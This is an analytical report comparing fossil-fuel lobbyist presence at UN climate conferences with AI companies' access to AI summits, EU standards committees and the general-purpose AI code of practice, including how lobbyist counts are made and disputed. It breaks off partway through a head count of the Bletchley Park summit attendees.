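# Industry presence at UN climate conferences compared with corporate access to AI governance forums

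## The forums compared and what capture means

The countries that have joined the UN climate convention meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP) to negotiate what to do about climate change. COP31 took place in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Coal, oil and gas companies have no vote there, but they send hundreds of people, and campaigners have long argued that the industry should stay away. Artificial intelligence (AI) has no single equivalent conference. AI companies meet governments at a series of international summits, sit on the committees that write European technical standards, and took part when the European Union drew up a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and power chatbots. Critics of both industries accuse them of what is usually called capture, in which businesses steer a process that ought to govern them.

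How far lessons from the UN climate conferences apply to AI governance depends first on how similar the forums are. They are less similar than one might expect given that both are accused of capture.

### Four forums

Only states decide at a COP. They do so by consensus, which in UN practice means that no government formally objects at the moment of adoption. The climate convention's secretariat, the UNFCCC (2025), explains in its guide for the officials who chair the talks that a government may dislike parts of a decision, and put its reservations on record, without blocking it. According to Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision making*, consensus applies by default because countries failed to agree on a voting rule in the early 1990s and have not agreed on one since. The UNFCCC's 1996 text of the draft rules shows the voting rule in bold type and marks it as the one that the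 conference does not apply.

Negotiators work out the wording in contact groups and informal consultations, and a plenary of all states then adopts it, amends it or sends it back. Companies attend either through an observer organisation, which has no right to decide, or with a badge from a government. Observers may attend plenaries unless a third of the states present object, and may speak after the governments if time allows. A single state can keep them out of informal consultations by objecting. The smallest meetings are closed to them unless the states decide otherwise.

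COP decisions vary in legal force. The International Court of Justice said in its July 2025 advisory opinion that a decision can create binding duties where the underlying treaty provides for it. The Court's example is a Paris Agreement clause that requires countries to supply information about their national climate plans in line with later decisions. Decisions can also amount to an agreement among the states on how to read the treaty, which anyone interpreting it must then take into account. Either way, the duty falls on states and applies to an oil company only once a government has turned it into national law.

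The AI summits have no underlying treaty and no standing rules of procedure. The host government sets the agenda and proposes a declaration that is not legally binding. Other governments choose whether to sign it, and the United States and Britain declined to in Paris in 2025. The series began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and moves to Geneva in 2027. Alanoca and Okolo's *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026) puts attendance at 100 in Bletchley, over 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in New Delhi in February 2026, the first summit to drop the invitation-only rule.

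Technical standards attract far less attention but matter more to a company's legal position. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets general duties for high-risk systems, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) recounts that CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, accepted the European Commission's request to write these standards in May 2023. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports over 1,000 contributing experts across five working groups and the national standards bodies, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says the members come largely from industry. The experts settle a draft by consensus, and the national bodies then vote on it. Consensus is a looser test here than at a COP, because a lone dissenter can be overruled if no important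 part of the interests concerned sustains its opposition on a substantive point.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider (a company that develops an AI model or system and places it on the market) gains a presumption of conformity by applying it. This means the provider counts as compliant with the matching duty unless an authority shows otherwise. For example, the Act describes how accurate an AI agent must be only in general terms, but a standard can specify a test for it to pass. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the Commission can issue its own "common specifications" only if the standards process fails. That process has been slow, and *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) found that the set of standards was still incomplete in January 2026.

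The code of practice does a similar job for general-purpose models. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) puts the AI Office, the Commission unit that organised the drafting, in the same category as the standards bodies, because both turn abstract legal requirements into specifications that a company can follow. The code differs from the standards in who wrote it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) credits the text to independent experts working in a "multi-stakeholder process". These experts chaired the working groups and wrote the drafts, while companies, academics and civil society groups sent comments. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, then confirmed that the code was adequate.

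Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can follow it to show that they meet the Act, with less paperwork than they would otherwise face. On the Commission's list, 28 organisations had signed in full, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must prove by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright, which bind every provider whether or not it signs. The code offers slightly weaker legal protection than a harmonised standard, because following it helps a company demonstrate compliance but does not create a presumption of compliance.

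| Forum | Who admits companies | Public list of participants | May companies draft? | What the output binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COP | Governments and accredited observer organisations | Yes, by name | Not as observers; a government can put company staff on its own team | States, and only in part |
| AI summits | The host government | No fixed rule | Not the declaration; they write pledges of their own | Nobody in law |
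| Standards committees (JTC 21) | National standards bodies, which appoint experts | No list of individual experts | Yes | Nobody directly; providers that follow a cited standard gain a presumption of conformity |
| Code of practice | The AI Office | The Commission's page on the code lists signatories, not participants | No; they comment on drafts by independent chairs | Nobody directly; signatories can use it to show compliance |

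The main difference is that companies at a COP attend a negotiation between states, while companies in a standards committee help write the text. An oil company that wants a sentence added to or removed from a COP decision needs a government to act for it. Removing a sentence is much easier than adding one, because one willing government can hold up a decision but no government can push one through alone. An AI company with an employee serving as an expert in a JTC 21 working group can propose a sentence directly, and may later rely on it to show that its product is lawful. The code of practice falls between these cases, and the summits resemble a COP but lack its legal framework.

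### What capture means

The idea of regulatory capture goes back to a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, *The theory of economic regulation*, which argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A state can give an industry things that are worth more to it than cash, such as barriers against new competitors, curbs on rival products and fixed prices. Cash is worth less because it draws in newcomers who want a share. Stigler gave the example of trucking rules in the early 1930s, when the railways were losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. He allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture",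 as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, although readers have identified it with the idea ever since.

*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews the theory and evidence of the following decades and gives the term a broad and a narrow sense. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes both. Broadly, capture is the process through which special interests affect state intervention of any kind. Narrowly, it is the process through which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that should control them. Neither sense suits the four forums very well. The broad sense would include any business that ever persuaded an official, while the narrow sense requires an agency and a monopolist, and a COP has neither. An intermediate sense works for both industries, in which capture is a state where a rule-making process serves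 the industry it should govern more than it serves the public.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest specific enough for others to dispute, show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry intended the move and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. An industry's profit from a rule does not prove capture, since the rule may suit the industry by accident or as a by-product of serving the public. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railways, because such a commission would come round to the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter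 ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but it shows only that one interested lawyer expected them to.

This is a strict standard, and Carpenter and Moss concede that it may miss real cases. They also insist that capture comes in degrees. It is strong when the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one, and weak when the industry has diluted a rule that still does more good than harm. In the closing chapter of the same volume, they write that compelling evidence no longer supports the older, more extreme diagnoses. Dickinson holds that AI is especially prone to capture, because the companies know things about their technology that officials do not, and treats this as a reason to legislate less. But if capture is weak, the remedy is to repair the rule or the process that made it, rather than to legislate less.

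Researchers disagree about whether industry has captured AI policy. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024. Most of the interviewees did not think that capture described US policy on general-purpose AI at the time, though many disliked how much influence the industry had. They mostly feared weak rules or none, whereas Stigler was describing strict rules that keep competitors out. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) see the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. Both papers could be right, since they are two years apart and the earlier one concentrates on the United States.

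### Presence, access and influence

Arguments about either industry tend to confuse presence, access and influence. Presence is admission to a forum. Access is the ability to reach the people who draft or decide. Influence is a change in what the forum decides.

Presence is weak evidence of access. An oil company employee with an observer badge can enter a COP but not the closed groups where governments often settle the hardest wording. A colleague on a government's delegation may be allowed into those groups, but a head count doesn't distinguish between the two. The New Delhi summit was open to the public, yet Alanoca and Okolo report that civil society organisations had no part in the main discussions on the day the heads of the big technology companies attended.

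Access is weak evidence of influence. US federal agencies publish most of the written comments they receive on a proposed rule, so researchers can compare what companies asked for with what they got. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Love of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023, in which roughly two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups, which Love explains as a way to build a record that will stand up in court. Other research surveyed in the paper found that businesses do have a disproportionate effect on final rules. In the paper's own data, 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters did in comments of equal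 length. This counts against the popular explanation that companies gain influence by overwhelming officials with technical material. The closed groups at a COP are harder to study this way, because only their outcomes go back to the parent body.

Even proven influence may not amount to capture. Wei and colleagues stress that companies often have technical knowledge that regulators need, and a company's proposed change can improve a rule. A match between a text and a company's wishes is even weaker evidence of capture, because a government that depends on oil revenue may want what oil companies want without being lobbied. A low head count does not rule out influence either, since a company with nobody at the conference can lobby its own ministry at home.

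In standards committees, presence and access are nearly the same, because the experts in a working group write the drafts. Access still does not guarantee influence, since other experts can resist a proposal and the national bodies can vote the draft down.

### Three safeguards

Governments and campaigners in the climate talks have debated or tried three kinds of safeguard. A disclosure rule requires participants to state whom they work for, who pays them or who sent them. A firewall keeps people with a conflicting commercial interest out of a particular stage of decision-making. Structured consultation sets who is heard, when and on which text, and what public record is kept.

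## How fossil-fuel representatives enter UN climate conferences and how they are counted

The effect any of these safeguards could have at a COP depends partly on how industry staff get in. A government or an observer organisation nominates each employee for a type of badge, and both the nominator and the badge type affect how close the employee can get to the negotiations.

### Four kinds of badge

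Companies get closest to the negotiations when their representatives join a government's official delegation, because delegates can enter closed-door sessions. The Independent noted this access when it reported that at least 164 fossil-fuel lobbyists held government badges at COP30 in Belém, Brazil. The figure comes from Kick Big Polluters Out (KBPO), a coalition of more than 450 campaign groups that publishes the best-known counts. Its *Fossil fuel lobbyists flood COP30 climate talks in Brazil* (2025) lists 22 such people in France's delegation, including TotalEnergies chief executive Patrick Pouyanné, and 17 in Norway's, including six senior executives of the national oil company Equinor. For COP29 in Baku a year earlier, Transparency International's *Lack of transparency over lobbying at UN climate talks undermines public trust* puts the number higher, at 339 people registered as state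 negotiators. Being registered as a negotiator does not prove that someone negotiated, since each government decides which members of its delegation speak for it.

A government can also give party overflow badges to people outside its negotiating team. Carbon Brief's *which countries have sent the most delegates to COP21?* found roughly 8,000 overflow participants in Paris in 2015, and for years their names did not appear on the official lists. According to Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026), 16,726 people registered with overflow badges for Antalya, most of them through governments, compared with 18,812 official delegates.

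It is less clear what access an overflow badge gives. KBPO describes "behind the scenes access to the inner workings of the negotiations", and Transparency International's *COP30 talks at risk* describes access to negotiations beyond that of the official delegation. Sabido (2026), in *EU governments at COP31*, says that places on European delegations gave lobbyists access to decision-makers and to private negotiating spaces closed to civil society. These are all campaigners' descriptions, and none specifies which rooms a badge holder can enter. It seems safe to say that the badge brings its holder close to a government's negotiators, but it is less certain that it admits the holder to the rooms where they negotiate.

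Guests of the host country have appeared as a category on the lists only in the last few years. Turkey registered 14,285 of them for COP31, while Brazil had 1,324 at COP30. A guest badge admits someone to the conference at the host's invitation, and it may be useful because the host usually also presides over the talks. Transparency International's *Transparency concerns at COP30* noted several large polluters among Brazil's guests.

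The remaining route runs through observer organisations, many of them trade associations. The UNFCCC secretariat accredits the organisation, which may then nominate anyone. Its nominees can hold side events and talk informally to delegates inside the restricted area where negotiations take place. Companies have used this route heavily. Global Witness' *Fossil fuel lobbyists attend UN climate talks* counted at least 6,581 attendances by trade association representatives between 2003 and the eve of COP28 in 2023, compared with 945 by people who declared that they worked for a fossil-fuel company. The International Emissions Trading Association (IETA), a business group that promotes carbon markets, brought 116 people to COP28 in Dubai, including staff of Shell, TotalEnergies and Equinor.

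The same person can enter by different routes in different years. EUobserver's *'7,200 fossil-fuel lobby passes' at 20 years of UN climate summits* reports that Pouyanné attended the 2022 conference on the delegation of a German non-governmental organisation and the 2025 conference in Belém on France's. A rule that covered only observers would have applied to him in 2022 but not in 2025. Bernard Looney, then head of BP, attended in 2022 with Mauritania's delegation.

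Restricting only observers would fall mostly on multinational oil companies, and less on national ones. In *Tracing inclusivity at UNFCCC conferences through side events and interest group dynamics*, Xie, Escher and colleagues traced who had nominated 2,347 of the delegates whom the Kick Big Polluters Out coalition (KBPO) identified at COP28. National oil companies mostly came with governments, largely those of developing countries, while international companies relied more on business associations based in rich countries. The United Arab Emirates, as host, nominated the largest share (7.6%), mainly from state-owned businesses.

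### How the coalition counts

Kick Big Polluters Out (KBPO) bases its count on a spreadsheet that the secretariat publishes at the start of each conference, provisionally listing everyone who has registered except support staff. The one for Antalya, UNFCCC's *Provisional list of registered participants*, came out on 10 November 2026, the day after the talks opened. It gives each person's delegation and any employer or other affiliation they declared.

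Kick Big Polluters Out's *KBPO’s fossil fuel lobbyist research* (2025) describes the coalition's method up to COP30. A delegate counts as a fossil-fuel lobbyist if their delegation or declared affiliation "can be reasonably assumed" to aim to influence policy in the interests of the fossil-fuel industry, or of a particular company and its shareholders. In practice, the researchers classify organisations and then count the people attached to them.

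A company qualifies if it has significant business in exploring for, extracting, refining, trading or transporting fossil fuels, or in selling electricity made from them, even if it has other businesses too. A trade association qualifies if fossil-fuel companies have a significant role on its board or among its members, if it says publicly that it represents the industry, or if it has recently lobbied for the industry's positions. Banks, law firms and consultancies are not counted if they can show that their clients come from a range of sectors. The coalition also left out agribusiness and other polluting industries.

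The researchers check the list line by line, using a script to pick out organisations identified in earlier years, and fact-checkers then review the results. For COP29, the researchers also searched the web for each organisation and used a language model to classify whether it met the definition. Investigators then checked the model's answers by hand. The coalition names organisations but not individuals.

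The table compares the lobbyist counts with the total number of people registered. The first three counts come from Global Witness' *Record number of fossil fuel lobbyists granted access to COP28 climate talks*. The fourth count and the registration totals for Dubai and Baku come from its *Fossil fuel lobbyists eclipse delegations from most climate-vulnerable nations at COP29*. The other totals come from McSweeney (2021), *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP26?*, McSweeney (2022), *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP27?*, and Carbon Brief (2025), *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP30?*

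| Conference | Fossil-fuel lobbyists (KBPO) | People registered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| COP26, Glasgow, 2021 | 503 | almost 40,000 | 1.3% |
| COP27, Sharm el-Sheikh, 2022 | 636 | over 33,000 | 1.9% |
| COP28, Dubai, 2023 | 2,456 | 97,372 | 2.5% |
| COP29, Baku, 2024 | 1,773 | 52,305 | 3.4% |
| COP30, Belém, 2025 | 1,602 | over 56,000 | 2.9% |

The number of fossil-fuel lobbyists rose almost fourfold at COP28, but most of that increase matches the growth of the conference, where registrations roughly tripled. COP28, held in Dubai, was also the first COP at which participants had to state whom they represented, and the coalition itself says this revealed many lobbyists who would previously have gone unnoticed. Part of the remaining increase therefore comes from better disclosure, though the size of that part is unknown.

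The share reported for COP30 also depends on the total used. KBPO reported that one in every 25 participants was a fossil-fuel lobbyist, its highest share on record and 12% higher than in Baku. Its count of 1,602 lobbyists implies a total of about 40,000 participants. Carbon Brief's total is more than 56,000, which would make the ratio one in 35 and mean that the share fell from Baku to Belém, provided that the two totals cover the same categories. KBPO presumably left some groups of participants out of its Belém total, which may be reasonable, but its claim of a record depends on that exclusion.

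All these figures are counts of people who registered, some of whom never came. Only after a conference ends does the secretariat publish final numbers, which are based on badges collected at the venue. For Dubai, the final total was a little over 80,000, compared with 97,372 on the provisional list.

### Why COP31 does not continue the series

The Kick Big Polluters Out (KBPO) coalition changed what it counted at COP31 in Antalya. Its *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) starts with scores from InfluenceMap, a think tank that grades companies and associations on how well their lobbying fits with climate policy. KBPO searched the provisional list for groups from any industry whose scores marked them as obstructive or notably out of line with climate policy, and found 103.

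The release divides the 103 groups into 60 fossil-fuel industry groups, 16 financiers of fossil fuels, 6 agriculture and food groups, 3 Big Tech groups and 20 that span several sectors. The categories add up to 105, perhaps because two groups each appear in two categories.

BNP Paribas sent 22 people, HSBC 19 and Amazon 12. The earlier method would not normally have counted any of them, because it exempted banks with varied clients and did not cover technology companies. But the new method omits any oil company that InfluenceMap has not scored, or has scored less harshly, no matter how many staff it sends.

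KBPO reported that 222 delegates from the 103 groups held overflow badges, 203 came with non-governmental organisations, 45 were guests of Turkey and 31 sat on official negotiating delegations, for a total of 501. Governments had supplied about half of them with either overflow or delegation badges, and about 6% were on negotiating teams.

Carbon Brief counted 92,934 people registered to attend in person, so the 501 made up about 0.5%. Without the 39,400 people it lists as "other/staff", the share is still only about 1%. Simply adding COP31 to the table would make it look as if the industry's presence had fallen by more than two-thirds in a year, and its share by even more.

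Part of the drop in the share comes from the larger size of the Antalya conference. The 1,602 people who registered for Belém made up 2.9% of that conference but would have made up only 1.7% of the one in Antalya. The rest of the fall, from 1.7% to 0.5%, combines the effect of the new definition with any real change in who came, and the release offers no way to separate the two. Evidence on whether attendance really fell is mixed. IETA's delegation shrank from 60 to 29, a comparison that doesn't depend on the definition of a lobbyist. But *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations* (Anderson, 2026) cites a separate count in which Italy brought 50 fossil-fuel representatives, up from 12 in Belém.

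Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, counted business delegates of all kinds, then those with ties to fossil fuels. Its preliminary figures for Australia, reported in *COP31* (Gulati, 2026), show 218 business and commercial participants in the country's delegation. Of these, 43 people from 23 organisations, almost one in five, had links to the fossil-fuel sector. Carbon Brief puts the whole delegation at 835, so the 43 were about 5% of it if both counts define the delegation the same way.

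Turkey hosted the conference and held its formal presidency, but Australia presided over the negotiations and had authority over the draft texts, according to Transparency International Australia's *Open letter to Minister Bowen* (2026). Companies with a stake in those texts therefore held badges from the government in charge of them. Gulati's figures do not break down Australia's 43 by badge type. Of the 780 business delegates registered by EU member states, 98% had overflow badges. If Australia did much the same, few of its 43 would have been on the negotiating team.

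### Objections to the counts

The most common complaint is that the definition is too broad. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) had 148 people at COP30, more than any other trade association on KBPO's list and about 9% of the total. "We do not represent any one sector," its deputy secretary general, Andrew Wilson, said in e-mc2.gr's *Fossil fuel lobbyists outnumber all Cop30 delegations except Brazil, report says*. Xie and colleagues' study partly supports the chamber. It found that staff of major oil and gas companies made up less than 10% of each of the ICC and IETA delegations at COP28, but a majority of the delegation from IPIECA, the oil industry's environmental association.

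KBPO answers that fossil-fuel companies have enough influence in these associations to shape their positions, and that anyone who accepts an association's badge has chosen to represent it in public. These are decent reasons to treat the ICC as an interested party, but weaker reasons to call a shipping or software executive on its delegation a fossil-fuel lobbyist.

The totals depend heavily on how broadly "fossil-fuel lobbyist" is defined. Kick Big Polluters Out's *Fossil fuel companies attending recent U.N. climate talks* (2025) counts 5,368 lobbyists from 859 organisations at the four conferences from COP26 to COP29, but only 180 of those organisations were oil and gas companies. Shell, BP, ExxonMobil and Chevron together sent 125 people under their own names, a little over 2% of the total, although others may have come with trade groups. The total equals the sum of the four yearly counts,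 so a lobbyist who attended all four conferences would be counted four times.

Even organisations that share the coalition's aims reach different counts for the same conference. Sabido, using KBPO's data, counts 84 fossil-fuel lobbyists whom EU governments brought to Belém. Transparency International's *COP Talks* (2026) finds 63 people with fossil-fuel links in those governments' delegations, and most of them worked for utilities, financial firms and infrastructure companies rather than oil and gas producers.

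Many energy companies also have large renewable businesses, and the method does not account for what each employee does. Électricité de France, Iberdrola and Britain's National Grid each had more than ten people among the delegates that Xie and colleagues studied. An engineer who builds offshore wind farms for such a company counts the same as a colleague who buys gas. KBPO's list of fossil-fuel trade associations at COP30 includes Abeeólica, the Brazilian wind-power association, with 60 people. The coalition replies that it cannot track what individuals do at a COP and can only go by the organisations they choose to represent. That is true, so the figures are better read as a count of people affiliated with organisations that have a stake in fossil fuels.

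Some of these people come to do business. Sabido reports, as a criticism, that lobbyists invited by European governments signed new gas deals at COP29. In Antalya, a business forum brought together more than 600 chief executives and other senior figures from nearly 300 organisations to discuss investment. KBPO holds that anyone who applies to attend a COP is trying to influence the debate on climate policy. Its count depends on this assumption, which a list of names cannot confirm. An executive who spends the fortnight selling gas has not necessarily lobbied anyone about the negotiated text. The same difficulty will arise at any AI summit that is also a trade fair.

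The coalition also argues that its figures are too low, because it can identify only delegates who declare a connection, and some declare nothing. That seems right, and some of the people it misses have a large interest in oil. But its broad definition also counts people who have little.

Both the counts and the criticisms of them depend on a public participant list that names employers, and a secretariat can stop publishing that information. The UN's biodiversity convention removed company affiliations from the participant list for its October 2026 summit in Armenia, as Sherrington, Carlile and Wear (2026) reported in *UN Fails to Disclose Company Names on Biodiversity Summit Delegates List*. They could still identify hundreds of representatives of industry bodies, but the list no longer linked delegates to companies. The AI standards committee JTC 21 has no public list of experts, so no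 one could make a count like KBPO's there.

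## AI companies at the international AI summits

A company can attend a COP through any friendly government or accredited observer organisation, but the host decides who attends an AI summit. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, point out that the series also lacks a secretariat to provide continuity. The rules on who may come and which sessions they may enter have changed considerably since 2023, but the hosts at Bletchley Park, Seoul and New Delhi all gave some company executives a place in sessions with heads of government.

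### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain hosted the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 and kept it small. Matt Clifford, who helped plan it, expected about 100 attendees, split roughly between ministers, company chief executives, academics and civil society. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reported Clifford as saying that the invitation list would be far shorter than a COP's.

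The first day consisted of roundtables, and the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) describe discussions among governments, leading AI companies, civil society and academia. Attendance was much narrower at the leaders' session on safety testing the next day. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), names the leaders of ten countries and the European Union alongside ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but no universities or civil society groups. In the statement, which set out shared aims and had no legal force, the governments and companies agreed to work together on testing new models for serious risks before and after release.

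Critics complained about Bletchley at the time. More than 100 signatories, including human rights organisations and trade unions, wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, about harms AI was already causing, such as inaccurate profiling and management by algorithm. A parallel series of events, the AI Fringe, included people who had no place at the summit. Jeni Tennison, who runs the campaign group Connected by Data, recounts this in the Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* and calls Bletchley "undoubtedly an exclusive affair". But Tennison also thinks the few civil society groups at the roundtables visibly influenced the chair's summary of the discussions.

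South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in May 2024. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the leaders met by video on the first day, and the invitation list was the same as at Bletchley. FE News reported the hosts' announcement that they would also invite a select number of industry leaders to explain how they were fulfilling the commitments they had made at Bletchley. Ministers met in person the next day, and the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists "key figures from industry, academia and civil society" among the participants.

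Governments and companies signed separate documents in Seoul. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders' declaration came from the same ten countries and the EU that had taken part in the testing session at Bletchley. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government announced on the opening day. They promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, to have accountable governance structures, and to be publicly transparent about their approach to safety. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

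### Paris and New Delhi

France tried to consult more widely before its summit in February 2025. It set up a steering committee and working groups with members from outside government, but Hickok and colleagues judge that their impact varied, and access to the main summit remained restricted. Tennison thinks the organisers genuinely tried to gather views from around the world, but that the wish to promote French innovation and attract investment ended up driving the agenda.

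Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, similarly criticises the Paris and New Delhi summits as trade events meant to bring private money into domestic AI projects. If that is right, the host has reason to invite a company both to influence its conduct as a developer and to attract its money as an investor. These aims could easily conflict, because a government hoping a company will build a data centre is not in the best position to press it for stricter safety commitments.

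The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was by far the easiest to enter. In *Time*, Perrigo (2026) called it the largest AI summit ever held. The Indian government set up working groups and expert groups beforehand, accredited events run by outside organisations, and included civil society sessions in the official programme. Hickok and colleagues helped organise one side event that brought together over 400 academics, campaigners, company staff and officials.

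Admission to the venue gave people little access to the heads of government. Two of the most prominent events were a roundtable for chief executives and a Leaders' Plenary, which prime minister Narendra Modi addressed on 19 February, according to India's World's *Business-to-Business Deals at India AI Impact Summit 2026*. Gupta (2026), in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, objected that labour leaders, human rights defenders and marginalised communities had no comparable platform, and that this arrangement put multinational companies on a par with sovereign states and let them negotiate possible rules directly with governments. The roundtable gave chief executives a form of access that the organisers gave to no other group outside government, though its existence does not show that anyone negotiated rules there.

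Gupta, a lawyer who founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, analysed the summit's 793 public events. Central and state government bodies helped organise about 40% of them, or roughly 320, while multinational companies and industry associations accounted for 35%, or roughly 280. If the two groups do not overlap, about 200 events were left for everyone else.

These figures are rough. Gupta published them on 15 February, the day before the summit opened, so they describe the planned programme. Gupta does not explain in the article how sessions with several organisers were classified, and a ministry and a company could easily have run one together. The industry category is also broad, covering AI start-ups and chambers of commerce as well as the largest technology companies. Sinha cites the analysis and credits it to the foundation, and Alanoca and Okolo cite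 Sinha, so all three articles rely on a single count by a group that campaigns on these issues.

Even an exact figure would measure only who organised the public events. These events are more like a COP's side events than its negotiations, and hosting a panel on AI in farming does not give a company any say over the summit declaration. The figures are better evidence of which subjects got attention. In a keyword analysis that the article calls rough, Gupta found that words such as "innovation", "growth" and "scale" filled the agenda, while terms such as "human rights" and "surveillance" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level plenaries.

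The strongest complaints concerned the day of Modi's speech. Hickok and colleagues write that the organisers did not let civil society attend that day, though heads of state and senior executives were there. Tennison differs slightly, writing in the Deccan Herald that most attendees of any kind could not get in and that the programme left no time for dialogue or dissent. An attendee from Mozilla, the non-profit group behind the Firefox browser, likewise writes in Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026) that many of the top sessions were "reserved for the few". These accounts suggest that the organisers closed the day to nearly everyone and made an exception for leading executives, rather than singling out civil society.

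Some of the exclusion was less deliberate. Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, noted that some people stayed away because the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. She was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room in the last slot of the last day.

According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), 89 countries and the EU endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Companies again made separate pledges. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments as two voluntary pledges that the Indian government announced and leading AI companies endorsed. The companies pledged to improve understanding of how people use AI, to inform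 policy on jobs and other matters, and to evaluate their models across languages and local contexts. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reports that the Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, named the Indian developers Sarvam and Soket among the participants.

The New Delhi pledges could be useful, especially for people whose languages AI models handle badly, but they require much less of companies than the Seoul pledges. To keep the Seoul pledges, a developer might have to abandon a model. The New Delhi pledges require it to share some data and run more tests.

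### Geneva and the UN dialogue

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications expects governments, international organisations, academics, companies and civil society to take part (*Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Before the summit, a series of events called Road to Geneva will include consultations open to businesses, researchers and campaigners. The office's announcement does not set out how Switzerland will choose participants or who will sit with the leaders.

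The Swiss government puts the cost of the Geneva AI Summit's main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors' money will not affect the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The press release gives no procedure for ensuring this. Still, the government concedes by making the promise that sponsorship could be a route to influence, and critics can hold the organisers to that promise.

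The United Nations runs a separate forum with more formal admission rules, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Companies, universities and non-governmental organisations had to supply a signed nomination letter on their letterhead. Individuals could not register without an organisation, and the organisers reviewed every request. Governments listed their delegations in a diplomatic note and could presumably include company employees, as many governments do at a COP.

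More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and representatives of over 1,000 other organisations, according to the United Nations. That total is not broken down by sector, so it does not show how many worked for AI companies.

Less was at stake in Geneva than at a COP, because the Dialogue is not a negotiation. It ends with a summary by its two co-chairs, who are both ambassadors. A government and a representative of another group jointly chaired each of the four thematic discussions. The UN has published the 1,532 written submissions that organisations and individuals sent beforehand. Civil society sent the largest share, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that only governments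 put capacity-building first in the submissions, while most other groups ranked safety highest.

The UN also published the names of those who gave money or other support to help participants from developing countries attend. They were two German political foundations, the ASEAN Foundation and the Slovak foreign ministry, and none was an AI company. Despite this greater openness, five civil society coalitions complained in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that direct engagement between governments and everyone else remained limited, though they praised the co-chairs. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027.

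### A head count for Bletchley

Bletchley is the easiest AI summit for which to estimate an industry share like the one Kick Big Polluters Out (KBPO) calculates for COPs. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees published the day before the summit began, names 46 academic and civil society organisations, 40 industry bodies, 27 governments and 7 multilateral organisations, a total of 120 excluding the British hosts.

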